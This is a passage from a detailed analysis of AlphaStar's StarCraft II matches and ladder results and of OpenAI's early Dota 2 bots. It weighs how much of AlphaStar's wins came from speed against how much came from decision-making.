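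In the imitation stage, the network learned from anonymised human games that Blizzard had released. This took about three days, according to the writer gwern's notes from DeepMind's broadcast. The trained network won 95 percent of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which DeepMind rated about level with a human in the gold league, the third-lowest of the ladder's seven divisions.

Even this was more than some specialists expected. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, explains that imitation usually breaks down in long tasks because mistakes compound. A small slip puts the imitator in a situation slightly unlike those in the human games, where it is more likely to slip again. Suppose the chance of a slip is ε at each of T decisions, and that every decision after the slip is bad. A slip at the first decision spoils T decisions, a slip at the second spoils T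 − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled decisions is then at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With 1,000 decisions and a one in 1,000 chance of a slip at each, the limit is about 500 spoiled decisions. In a game twice as long, it is about 2,000, which is all of them. These limits describe the worst case, and AlphaStar evidently did much better.

### A league of agents

The imitator was still far below professional level. DeepMind used copies of it, called agents, to start a league in which they played one another. Ordinary self-play works poorly in StarCraft because some strategies beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said that simple versions of self-play often got stuck on one strategy or forgot how to beat older ones. The league was meant to prevent this:

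1. DeepMind copied an existing agent. The original stayed in the league as a fixed opponent, while the copy went on learning.
2. The copy played other members of the league, and more often those that tended to beat it.
3. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, changed its parameters so that choices that led to wins became more likely.
4. DeepMind added new copies and repeated the process.

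Most agents received a reward only for winning. To keep the league varied, DeepMind gave some agents other goals, such as beating one particular opponent. Vinyals gave the example of an agent that received 1 point for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one Disruptor, a unit that fires a large explosive charge. AlphaStar's variety therefore came from the researchers' choices as well as the agents' own experience.

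The league ran for 14 days, and each agent used 16 of Google's specialised AI chips. In that time, an agent could play the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft, or about ten million ten-minute games. Early on, risky surprise attacks, such as building armed towers beside the enemy's base, did well. Later agents learned to beat these attacks and invested more in their economies.

DeepMind calculated the mixture of agents that would be hardest for any opponent in the league to exploit, known as a Nash distribution, and drew a different agent from it for each game. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash distribution is one third each of rock, paper and scissors. The agents did not learn during a match, and each could run on a single desktop graphics processor.

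### Ten wins in December

The two professionals, TLO and MaNa, were teammates at the esports club Team Liquid. TLO was ranked 44th in the world and MaNa 13th, according to *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019).

| Date | Opponent | Interface | Time in training league | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2018 | TLO, ranked 44th | raw | about 7 days | won 5–0 |
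| 19 December 2018 | MaNa, ranked 13th | raw | about 14 days | won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | camera | 7 days | lost 0–1 |

TLO's ranking overstates how hard he was to beat, because he earned it playing Zerg but had to play AlphaStar as Protoss. DeepMind described him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, which would put him among the top 200 on a regional ladder. TLO placed himself in the top 1 percent of Protoss players but not at professional level, according to Brown in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. MaNa was the better test because he specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

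DeepMind announced that the matches had taken place under professional conditions and "without any game restrictions". The Escapist objected to this phrase and argued that the terms heavily favoured AlphaStar. The agents did play the full game, with all the Protoss units and buildings. But a professional has to prepare for three races and a changing set of maps, while AlphaStar had prepared for one race on one map, Catalyst. DeepMind chose this limit to shorten training and said the same method would work for any race. Vinyals later said that the team had accidentally tested its agents on other maps, where they played decently but not as well.

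The agents played very differently from one another. Against TLO, one won with an early attack from a single base, another with Carriers, large and expensive warships, and a third with masses of Disruptors. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the fan site TL.net, lists several decisions that professionals would question. The agents built more workers than their mineral fields could use efficiently, hurt their own armies with Disruptors and attacked defended high ground.

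MaNa blamed his defeat partly on not knowing what to expect. He saw AlphaStar build many troop-production buildings and feared an imminent all-out attack, so he spent too much on defence and neglected his economy. But AlphaStar never committed everything to one attack and always had an economy to fall back on. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, reported that when some viewers said MaNa had played badly, TLO replied that it was very difficult to face an unfamiliar opponent that played so differently from a human.

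### How MaNa won the live game

For the broadcast on 24 January, which more than 55,000 people watched, DeepMind prepared a new agent with a camera interface, so unlike the earlier agents it could not follow the whole map at once.

AlphaStar started better than MaNa. It raided his workers with Oracles, which are fast flying units, and one contributor to the TL.net discussion who studied the replay thought AlphaStar was close to winning. It had a higher income and a stronger army, mostly Stalkers, which are mobile ground units that shoot from a distance.

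MaNa then loaded Immortals, heavy ground units that are strong against Stalkers, into a flying transport called a Warp Prism. Whenever the transport threatened AlphaStar's base, the agent brought nearly its whole army back to defend. MaNa withdrew out of sight until the army left, then returned. A good human player would have kept a few Stalkers at home or built a Phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot down other air units. Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote a critical analysis of the matches, noted that the agent instead followed the transport with three Oracles, which cannot attack air units.

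AlphaStar's army went back and forth instead of attacking, which gave MaNa time to build the large force of Immortals that won him the game. He said afterwards that AlphaStar's greatest weakness was its stubborn reliance on basic units. He had also copied its habit of building more workers than usual, and thought this had helped him.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have trained for too short a time, or all the agents may have had weaknesses like this one and MaNa needed a few games to find it. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training mattered most. The agent was worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and it had trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO. Those agents had lost 94 percent of their league games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

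DeepMind thought the camera made little difference. In its internal league, an agent with a camera became almost as strong as one with the raw interface, and both passed an estimated MMR of 7,000. But these ratings came from games against other agents. If none of those opponents used a Warp Prism the way MaNa did, an agent could earn a very high rating without learning to defend against it. The December agents may therefore have had the same weakness.

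### How fast AlphaStar acted

DeepMind presented AlphaStar as slower than its human opponents. It averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Silver said that about 250 milliseconds of this was the wait between looks at the game, and that the network's calculation and the communication with the game took about 50 each. The network set the length of each wait, so a given reaction could be faster or slower than average.

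TLO's figure is misleading. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note to its chart explaining that he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command while held down. His use of key combinations to move units between control groups, the sets of units or buildings a player can select with one key, raised his count further. His rate peaked at about 2,000 APM. According to Korzekwa, a suitably adjusted keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, or over 6,000 APM. When Korzekwa added pointless commands to his own game against the built-in opponent, his average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.

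The average also hides what AlphaStar did in short bursts. Vinyals said that DeepMind had set limits based on human statistics, after consulting TLO and Blizzard:

| Period | Highest average APM allowed | Actions allowed in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

An agent could use all 50 actions in one second and then do nothing for four, reaching 3,000 APM for that second without breaking the limit. More importantly, it could act slowly while the game was quiet and save its actions for a battle, when each one mattered most.

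Korzekwa extracted each player's commands from the recording of the second game against MaNa, for example, and counted them in five-second blocks. By this count, MaNa was faster both on average and at his peak. He averaged 270 actions per minute (APM) over the whole game, and AlphaStar averaged 180. MaNa's fastest block was 615 APM, or about 51 actions, and AlphaStar's was 495, or about 41.

But MaNa reached his peak of 51 actions near the beginning, when little was happening. He was switching his selection between his workers and his main building without giving new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers, and these actions had hardly any effect on the game. AlphaStar reached its peak of 41 actions near the end, in the battle that probably decided the game, and nearly all of them had a purpose. In those few seconds it moved its army into MaNa's base while avoiding spots where it would be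 vulnerable, concentrated fire on his weakest units, and lifted others off the ground so that they could not fight. Once most of his army was gone, it redirected units to attack his workers. It also gave a few orders at its own base.

To see whether a human could fight at that speed, Korzekwa examined 15 recordings of games between professionals and compared the players' peak speeds with AlphaStar's against MaNa.

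| Five-second peak | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals in combat | mostly 200 to 350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in a win over MaNa | just under 500 |

A few professionals had higher peaks of actions per minute (APM) in combat, but these seemed to include repeated clicks or orders to produce new units. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM counting only fighting actions. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times.

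These measurements are rough because Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. But he looked for recordings of players known for their speed, which should have made the gap look smaller. The evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than professionals do is fairly strong.

The forum thread *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises Pietikäinen's article as finding even higher peaks, of more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. Vinyals explained that Blizzard's counter counts some actions more than once, which could explain why these figures exceed DeepMind's limit of 600. APM figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same counter. Korzekwa used the same tool for AlphaStar and the professionals, so his comparison is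 more reliable than the highest number that appeared on screen.

### What the raw interface added

The raw interface gave AlphaStar two advantages that action counts don't measure. It could play without a camera, and it could specify exactly which unit to command. A human has to find that unit in a moving crowd and click on it, and often misses.

Both advantages mattered in the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had Stalkers and MaNa had Immortals, which normally win that fight. AlphaStar divided its Stalkers into groups and attacked from three sides at once, over an area too large for one screen. Stalkers can learn to "blink", or teleport a short distance, and AlphaStar used this to move damaged ones out of danger while the rest kept firing. MaNa would have had to keep moving his camera to see all three fights.

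DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had its own focus of attention. Its agents switched between places on the map about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as MaNa and TLO did. But unlike a human player, AlphaStar did not lose sight of one place when it looked at another.

David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, wrote in a 2020 thesis that changing how a player interacts with a game distorts the game. He used chess as an example. With no time limit, a computer can attack chess by brute force, and with a limit of one microsecond, it has almost no opportunity to plan. Similarly, Stalkers are a much better unit for a player who can control each one separately, so AlphaStar had less need to build anything else.

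### Did speed decide the games?

Pietikäinen criticized DeepMind most harshly. Boing Boing quoted him as saying that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to restrict it to what a human could physically do and probably knew it. Human players click far more than they need to, and he suspected that AlphaStar had learned this habit in the imitation stage. He thought DeepMind had to set a high limit on its actions because useless clicks would have used up most of a strict one. The high limit left room for bursts of useful actions that no human could match.

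Vinyals's answers partly support this account. He agreed that the agents often repeated commands unnecessarily and that this probably came from imitation. He also said that early agents with very low APM limits did not micromanage at all. But a contributor to the forum thread objected that useless clicks would have given AlphaStar no advantage, and that if the clicks were effective, the habit of clicking needlessly was not the problem. Pietikäinen's explanation works only if AlphaStar clicked uselessly in quiet periods and effectively in battle. That is possible, but nothing DeepMind published shows why it chose those particular limits. His charge that DeepMind knew the limits were too loose is weaker, since it had consulted a professional about them.

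DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, not because of its click rate, its reaction time or the raw interface. It cited AlphaStar's lower average APM, its 350-millisecond delay and the strength of the agent that used the camera. For the reasons above, the average is poor evidence. The camera agent's strength doesn't rule out speed as a cause, because DeepMind reported no tighter action limit for that agent. In the note of 29 January, DeepMind conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

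MaNa, who had played six of the eleven games, agreed with the critics on this point. He thought unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's play and that AlphaStar had won whenever the armies were similar in size. He saw few crucial decisions in the games and attributed his defeat to "mechanics", meaning the speed and accuracy of play.

Still, speed alone can't explain the result. Older bots, such as the Norwegian one that Song beat in Seoul, acted many times faster than AlphaStar and still lost to professionals. AlphaStar also had to build a working economy, choose when to fight, and retreat from battles it was losing. A contributor to the forum thread added that in most fights, with six to ten units on each side, AlphaStar acted about as fast as its opponent but chose better actions.

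A former semi-professional player went further in a comment on Korzekwa's article, arguing that good players are limited by how fast they can think, not how fast they can move their fingers. He said MaNa could press keys at 600 APM but could not think of 600 useful things to do in a minute. On this view, AlphaStar was fast in combat because it thought fast, which is the same skill that separates professionals from amateurs. This seems right as an account of what makes people good at StarCraft. It is less convincing as a defence of the comparison, because humans also have to spend time and attention aiming a mouse and searching the map, and AlphaStar did not.

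Pietikäinen wanted a limit on speed so that the result would measure strategy, much as a scientist holds other factors constant. He did not think the issue was fairness. The evidence supports his concern about speed. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics believed. To settle the question, the same agents would have to play MaNa again under a strict limit, which they did not do in the December games. DeepMind imposed tighter limits later in 2019, and an interviewee in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* said that the agents soon used more varied strategies instead of winning with one favoured unit and a perfect attack. This suggests that the looser limits had shaped how the January version played.

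### What eleven games can show

If MaNa and AlphaStar had been equally strong, AlphaStar would have had a (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, chance of winning all five December games. With a 55 percent chance of winning each game, it would still have swept the series only about 5 percent of the time. AlphaStar was therefore very probably the stronger side under those conditions, but it is unclear by how much. A 70 percent chance per game would have produced a 5–0 result about one time in six, so the score is consistent with both a system somewhat better than MaNa and one that would almost never lose to him.

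The single live game is even weaker evidence of AlphaStar's average strength, because even an agent that beats MaNa 80% of the time would lose one game in five. How AlphaStar lost is more informative than the score, because a professional would not have kept making the same mistake.

The results also don't show how AlphaStar would have done against the world's best players, on unfamiliar maps, or against other races. A StarCraft AI researcher writing for Game Developer expected that more training could overcome the limits on maps and races. He admitted he had been wrong to think professional-level play was still several years away.

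The largest gap comes from the change of agent after every game. TLO and MaNa faced eleven agents between them and never played the same one twice. The next agent might not share a weakness they had noticed in the last, so they had little chance to find an exploit and use it again. The 10–0 score therefore measures how well the agents did against someone facing each of them for the first time, and nobody outside DeepMind had yet played any of them twice.

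## AlphaStar on the public StarCraft II ladder, 2019

In July 2019, Blizzard invited StarCraft II players in Europe to join an experiment in which they might meet AlphaStar in an ordinary ranked game, without knowing which opponent it was. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported the results in Nature that October, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind tested nine agents on the ladder, each in at least 30 games, whereas TLO and MaNa had earlier met a new agent in every game.

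### Tighter limits

DeepMind worked out the new conditions with Blizzard and professional players, including TLO.

| | December 2018 matches | Ladder games, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | all three, as and against |
| Maps | one | four of the seven in use |
| View of the game | raw interface | camera-like interface |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, perhaps counted differently |
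| Opponents | two professionals | whoever the ladder supplied |

Blizzard had changed the set of ladder maps a few weeks before the test. DeepMind did not retrain its agents and had them play only on the four maps that remained from the old set. This was a small concession, because human players can also reject three of the seven maps.

AlphaStar now had to move a camera and could place buildings only within its view. For an enemy unit outside the view, it received little more than the owner and position, roughly what a human learns from a dot on the overview map. In January, DeepMind had thought that a camera made little difference, but a later test suggested that it mattered. Agents trained only to imitate humans won 96 percent of their games against the built-in "Elite" opponent without the camera restriction and 87 percent with it.

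The new speed limit was 22 actions in any five-second window, not counting duplicates. DeepMind explained that one action could include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's own counter might record as three actions. The limit therefore allowed 264 actions per minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 by the game's. Camera movements also counted toward the 22, although the game doesn't count them. It is unclear whether January's limit of 50 counted actions in the same way, but Blizzard Entertainment said in its notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, that the new caps were stricter, including the cap on peak speed.

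Vinyals and colleagues also compared the effective actions per minute (APM) of the final agents with that of human players on the ladder. Peak effective APM here means the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1 percent of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
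| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average and clearly slower at its peak, but the human peaks probably still include some actions that served no purpose. The highest human figure for Zerg was 4,166 effective actions per minute, or about 69 a second, which is faster than anyone can deliberately click. The comparison also doesn't separate fights from quiet periods, and the dispute over the January matches was mainly about speed in fights.

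A separate experiment suggests that the agents did not depend on the full allowance. DeepMind trained versions with different speed limits and rated them on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores zero. The ratings were 1,540 with the normal limit, 1,536 with half of it, 1,419 with a quarter of it, and 1,392 with no limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an unlimited agent may spend its training on refining fights instead of learning varied strategies. However, these were short training runs on one map, so an unlimited agent might have caught up with more time.

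AlphaStar also reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds, measured from when the game produced an observation to when it carried out the agent's response. The agent decided in advance when to observe the game again, on average after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds, and it could not respond to unexpected events in between.

### What a human at a screen still lacked

The StarCraft question in the researchers' survey required video input, but AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties from the game. The list included information that a human has to remember or work out, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, the time until a unit can fire again, or the presence of a unit hidden behind another. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar might be able to tell that it had the advantage when 32 units faced 31, but he considered such cases marginal because people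 are good at judging armies by intuition.

AlphaStar did not use a mouse. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, while a human has to draw a box around them or assign them to a key beforehand. It chose targets from a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the map, which limited its precision. Vinyals estimated that precision at about half the width of a medium-sized unit. Vinyals and colleagues judged AlphaStar's aim less accurate than a human's within the camera's view and more accurate outside it.

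The public descriptions made AlphaStar's camera limits sound stricter than they were. Blizzard told players that AlphaStar received no information about its opponent outside the camera's view and could move units only to places within it. According to the Nature paper, AlphaStar received the positions of visible enemies outside the view and could give some orders there.

TLO thought the result was fair. He said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but theoretically achievable by a human, and that it now missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He could compare it with the earlier version, which he had played, but he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no idea of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between people and computers.

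### Agents that train by finding weaknesses

MaNa had won the live game in January by repeating one trick with a flying transport. To make such weaknesses rarer, DeepMind added "exploiters" to the training league, agents whose purpose was to find strategies that beat the others. Silver compared them to a boxer's sparring partners. The new league trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, starting from agents that had imitated human games:

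- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. These were the ones that later played on the ladder.
- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy as a future opponent and reset the exploiter to the imitation stage, so that it would look for another weakness.
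- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no saved agent in the league could handle. After saving a copy, DeepMind reset them only a quarter of the time.

DeepMind never reset the main agents to their starting point during training. The main agents played 35 percent of their games against one another, 50 percent against saved agents from the whole league, and 15 percent against any earlier main agents they could no longer beat and any old main exploiters they still struggled to beat.

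As in the earlier league, agents met difficult opponents more often. If an agent has a chance x of beating a particular saved opponent, that opponent's weight in the draw is

(1 − x)ᵖ

where p is a positive number that the researchers choose. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.5, and one that it beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.1. The harder opponent therefore comes up five times as often. With p = 2, it comes up 25 times as often. An opponent that the agent always beats never comes up. Without this weighting, an agent that beat 99 opponents and always lost to the hundredth would win 99 percent of its games and have little reason to fix the problem.

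Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They calculated the main agents' Elo and how well each league as a whole performed when both sides chose the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
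| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

By the paper's rating formula, a 284-point lead means winning roughly 70 percent of games. The exploiters clearly helped, but the result comes from Protoss games on a single map against other agents. Some of those opponents were league exploiters, so agents that had trained against exploiters had already faced this kind of opponent. The result doesn't measure how much harder the agents became for people to exploit.

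Training on human games helped even more than the exploiters did. An agent trained without any human data reached only 149 Elo, well below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent at 418. An agent that began by imitating human games, with nothing to keep it close to them afterwards, reached 1,020. DeepMind raised this to 1,540 by also penalising the agent for departing too far from human choices and rewarding it for following build orders from human games. In BBC News' *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, Silver called finding strategies without such guidance a "needle in a haystack problem", because a good plan may need many unlikely steps that each look bad when the agent takes them.

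### The anonymous games

DeepMind tested the agents at three stages: after imitation alone (30 games per race), after 27 days in the league (60 per race) and after all 44 days (30 per race), for 360 games in all. Most players on the ladder had opted in, and its normal matchmaking chose opponents from among them. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names so that people would play as they usually did, and Silver described the trial as "like a blind experiment". The agents did not learn from these games.

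The imitation agents had an average rating of 3,699, higher than 84 percent of players. The agents trained for 27 days reached the top 0.5 percent, and their ratings were still rising when DeepMind had to stop the test because players had found the accounts.

People began looking for AlphaStar as soon as Blizzard announced the trial. They posted recordings of suspicious games on Reddit, where commenters picked out three accounts on the European server that seemed to play like a program, according to CGTN's *Where's AlphaStar?* (2019). Scientific American reported two of the clues: the three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over about the same period, and the recordings showed actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a human. The second clue is in tension with TLO's view that nothing AlphaStar did was beyond a human in theory.

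For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and changed them regularly. No single account then had enough games for a reliable ladder rating, so DeepMind calculated the ratings itself with a formula from Blizzard. The chance that a player with rating r beats an opponent with rating s is about

Φ((r − s)/568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into 50 percent. A lead of 100 points gives a 57 percent chance and a lead of 568 gives 84 percent. DeepMind took the rating that made each agent's actual results most likely. As a check, it applied the same method to TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, almost the same as his ladder average of 6,336.

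| Final agent | Rating | Wins in 30 games | Share of players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% |

The Terran and Zerg agents won the same number of games but have different ratings because the Terran agent's opponents were stronger.

Thirty games is a small sample. Vinyals and colleagues report that Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to estimate a new professional's rating to within 50 points, but their own formula implies more uncertainty. Over 30 games against equal opponents, chance alone gives the win rate a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Each percentage point corresponds to about 14 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 130 points. This leaves it uncertain whether the Protoss agent was better than the Terran one, but has little effect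 on the main result. Even if the Zerg agent's true rating was 260 points lower, or two standard errors, it was still above 99.5 percent of players.

### What "99.8 percent" covers

DeepMind announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. These were the about 90,000 people on the European server who had played enough in recent months to receive a league placement. Professionals play on the same ladder, and AlphaStar's final agents often played against them, although The Register (2019) described the comparison group as amateurs.

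In a group this large, the remaining 0.2 percent includes most of the players meant by "professionals" in a forecast. By the percentages above, about 63 players in Europe ranked above the Protoss agent, 126 above the Terran agent and 216 above the Zerg agent. The Zerg agent was thus close to the 200-player cutoff for Grandmaster. The comparison did not include the ladder in South Korea, where many of the strongest professionals play.

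Vinyals told reporters that probably 50 to 100 players worldwide could still beat AlphaStar, according to Fortune. That estimate looks low for the Terran and Zerg agents, since more than 100 accounts ranked above each of them in Europe alone, though some of those accounts may belong to the same person.

TLO was rated higher than all three agents, though he had ranked only 44th in the world when he played AlphaStar in December. The best players were further ahead. Against a player rated 7,000, near the top of the scale, Blizzard's formula gives the Protoss agent about a 10 percent chance of winning a game, the Terran agent 5 percent and the Zerg agent 2 percent. These estimates assume that AlphaStar would do as well against champions as its rating predicts, but a champion who had studied its games might beat it more often.

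### Weaknesses in the replays

DeepMind published recordings of all the games, and professionals found mistakes in them that they would not expect from such a highly rated player. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, one of the top three professionals in the UK, played against AlphaStar and watched others do so. He told BBC News about a game in which the opponent built an army of only air units, and AlphaStar did not adapt and lost. Sekha found this interesting because it is usually weaker players who choose such odd armies.

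DeepMind had tried to prepare AlphaStar for unusual play. It tested the main agents against 17 human strategies that it had kept out of the league, including early flying units, and they handled more of these as training went on. Sekha's example shows that they were still not safe against every unusual army. It also fits the objection of Churchill, who refereed the paper for Nature and told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

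Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, the UK's top player, studied games in which AlphaStar played Zerg and thought its behaviour was unusual for a Grandmaster. He said it often made inefficient strategic decisions but carried out its plans very well and could handle many tasks at once. His account suggests that much of AlphaStar's rating still came from mechanical skill, even under the new limits.

TLO disagreed about AlphaStar's judgement. He thought it was very good at assessing its position and chose exactly the right moments to fight and retreat. He had also seen it blow up its own units with weapons that damage everything in an area, and said it controlled some units better than a human and others worse. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised DeepMind, said it was as fast as the best professionals and had a style entirely its own. MaNa welcomed the new limits but could still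 spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

The comments are largely compatible because they concern different skills. Deciding whether to join a fight depends mostly on comparing two armies, which AlphaStar had practised in millions of games. Responding to an all-air army means noticing early that the usual plan will fail and changing what to build.

The trial could not show how quickly people would learn to exploit these weaknesses. Probably few opponents played the same agent often, and those who did were not supposed to know it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

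### Serral at BlizzCon

Two days after the paper appeared, Blizzard let visitors to BlizzCon in Anaheim play against AlphaStar on computers in the convention's arcade, Digital Trends (2019) reported. Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, said at the opening ceremony that anyone who tried "will not win", according to mxdwn Games (2019).

Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion and a much stronger player than TLO or MaNa, was one of those who tried. He apparently lost most of his games, though the exact score is uncertain. He was playing on the convention's equipment instead of his own, which is a handicap for someone who relies on hundreds of precise keystrokes and mouse movements a minute. The games were also informal, and he could not prepare as he would for a tournament.

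A contributor to the TL.net thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) recalled an earlier game in which Serral beat AlphaStar's Terran agent. If Serral did lose most of the BlizzCon games, those losses are poor evidence that AlphaStar was the better player. They show that it could take games from a world champion under casual conditions, which its ladder rating would also lead us to expect occasionally.

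### Whether DeepMind had finished

DeepMind considered its benchmark met and told Scientific American that it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. It presented AlphaStar as the first program to reach the highest league of a major esport while playing the unrestricted game. That description of the ladder result was reasonable, apart from the three missing maps. But reaching the highest league was a lower standard than DeepMind had set in Go, where its program had beaten the best player in the world. Silver told BBC News that the lab "may rest at this point" rather than try to reach the level of elite players.

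Churchill objected that StarCraft was "nowhere near being 'solved'". Hayward thought AlphaStar needed more time to produce innovations of its own, and said it would be "a bit disappointing" if the project ended there. Chess programs had overtaken people by finding abnormal moves that proved stronger than human ones.

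## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI started with a one-on-one version of Dota 2. On 11 August 2017 its bot played Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International in Seattle. The bot won the first game in under ten minutes, and Dendi gave up the second soon after it began.

### The one-on-one bot and how people beat it

Announcing the win in *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI said its bot could beat the world's top professionals "under standard tournament rules". The bot played one-on-one games, which some tournaments include and OpenAI had not simplified, but which are a small part of Dota 2. Dot Esports reported that both players used the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and fought in the middle lane. There was no draft or teamwork, and a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. The bot also reacted in 67 milliseconds, several times faster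 than a person, and OpenAI later acknowledged that such differences matter most in one-on-one games.

OpenAI announced that the bot had gone undefeated against many top professionals that week, but its *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a slightly more mixed record. The bot beat Arteezy, whom OpenAI called the best overall player, 10–0. But the professional Pajkatt won one game of three by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with a wand at that stage. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training.

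Pajkatt and the two other players who faced the bot that day agreed that SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, would work out how to beat it. SumaiL lost 6–0 three days later and called the bot unbeatable, though he apparently won two of three games against the previous day's version.

Visitors to the tournament did better. They played more than 1,000 games against the bot, and Valve offered 50 prizes for beating it. Winners had claimed all 50 by the end of the night, according to htxt, and Dot Esports noted that they were not professionals. OpenAI identified three successful tricks:

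- A player attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared and led them around the map. Eventually dozens of creeps were chasing the player, and the bot's tower fell.
- A player bought two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which gave a large advantage in speed. This made an early kill easy, and the player then needed only one more.
- A skilled player killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five of Shadow Fiend's "razes", bursts of magical damage, in quick succession.

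OpenAI thought it could fix each of these the same way as the wand. It did not expect that approach to work in five-on-five games, where a system would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

### A target with a deadline

After Dendi's defeat, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told people to wait for the next year's International, when the company would try the five-on-five game, according to Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018). On 25 June 2018, OpenAI said it aimed to beat "a team of top professionals" at The International that August, "subject only to a limited set of heroes", but warned, "We may not succeed".

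This forecast has an event, a deadline and a condition, but no probability. OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman later told Synced that he had given the bots a "fifty-fifty shot" against professionals since May, when the bots first beat a team of his colleagues. By June they had also won two of their first three games against a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile. OpenAI had expected to lose those games badly.

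But the bots had won at a heavily restricted version of Dota 2. In *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, Paez compared it to tee-ball and predicted that the bots would have no chance against a coordinated professional team. He objected most to the rules that made both sides use the same heroes and barred them from placing wards or fighting the monster Roshan. OpenAI lifted all three restrictions in July, although many commenters had expected that to take another year.

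| | June 2018 | 5 August | The International, 22–23 August | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | the same five for both teams | 18, drafted | 18, line-ups set by a third party | heroes' abilities combine with and counter one another |
| Wards | banned | allowed | allowed | they reveal areas hidden by the fog of war |
| Roshan | banned | allowed | allowed | killing it yields an item that revives a dead hero |
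| Couriers | five, invulnerable | five, invulnerable | one, which enemies can kill | they bring healing and other items to heroes |
| Items | six banned | Bottle and Divine Rapier banned | Bottle and Divine Rapier banned | Bottle restores health, and Divine Rapier adds great damage |
| Illusions | banned | banned | banned | a player must control several units at once |

Reports disagree about when the item Bottle was introduced. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) lists it among the items allowed at The International, but Berner and colleagues give the date as 12 October. OpenAI increased the bots' reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds in July.

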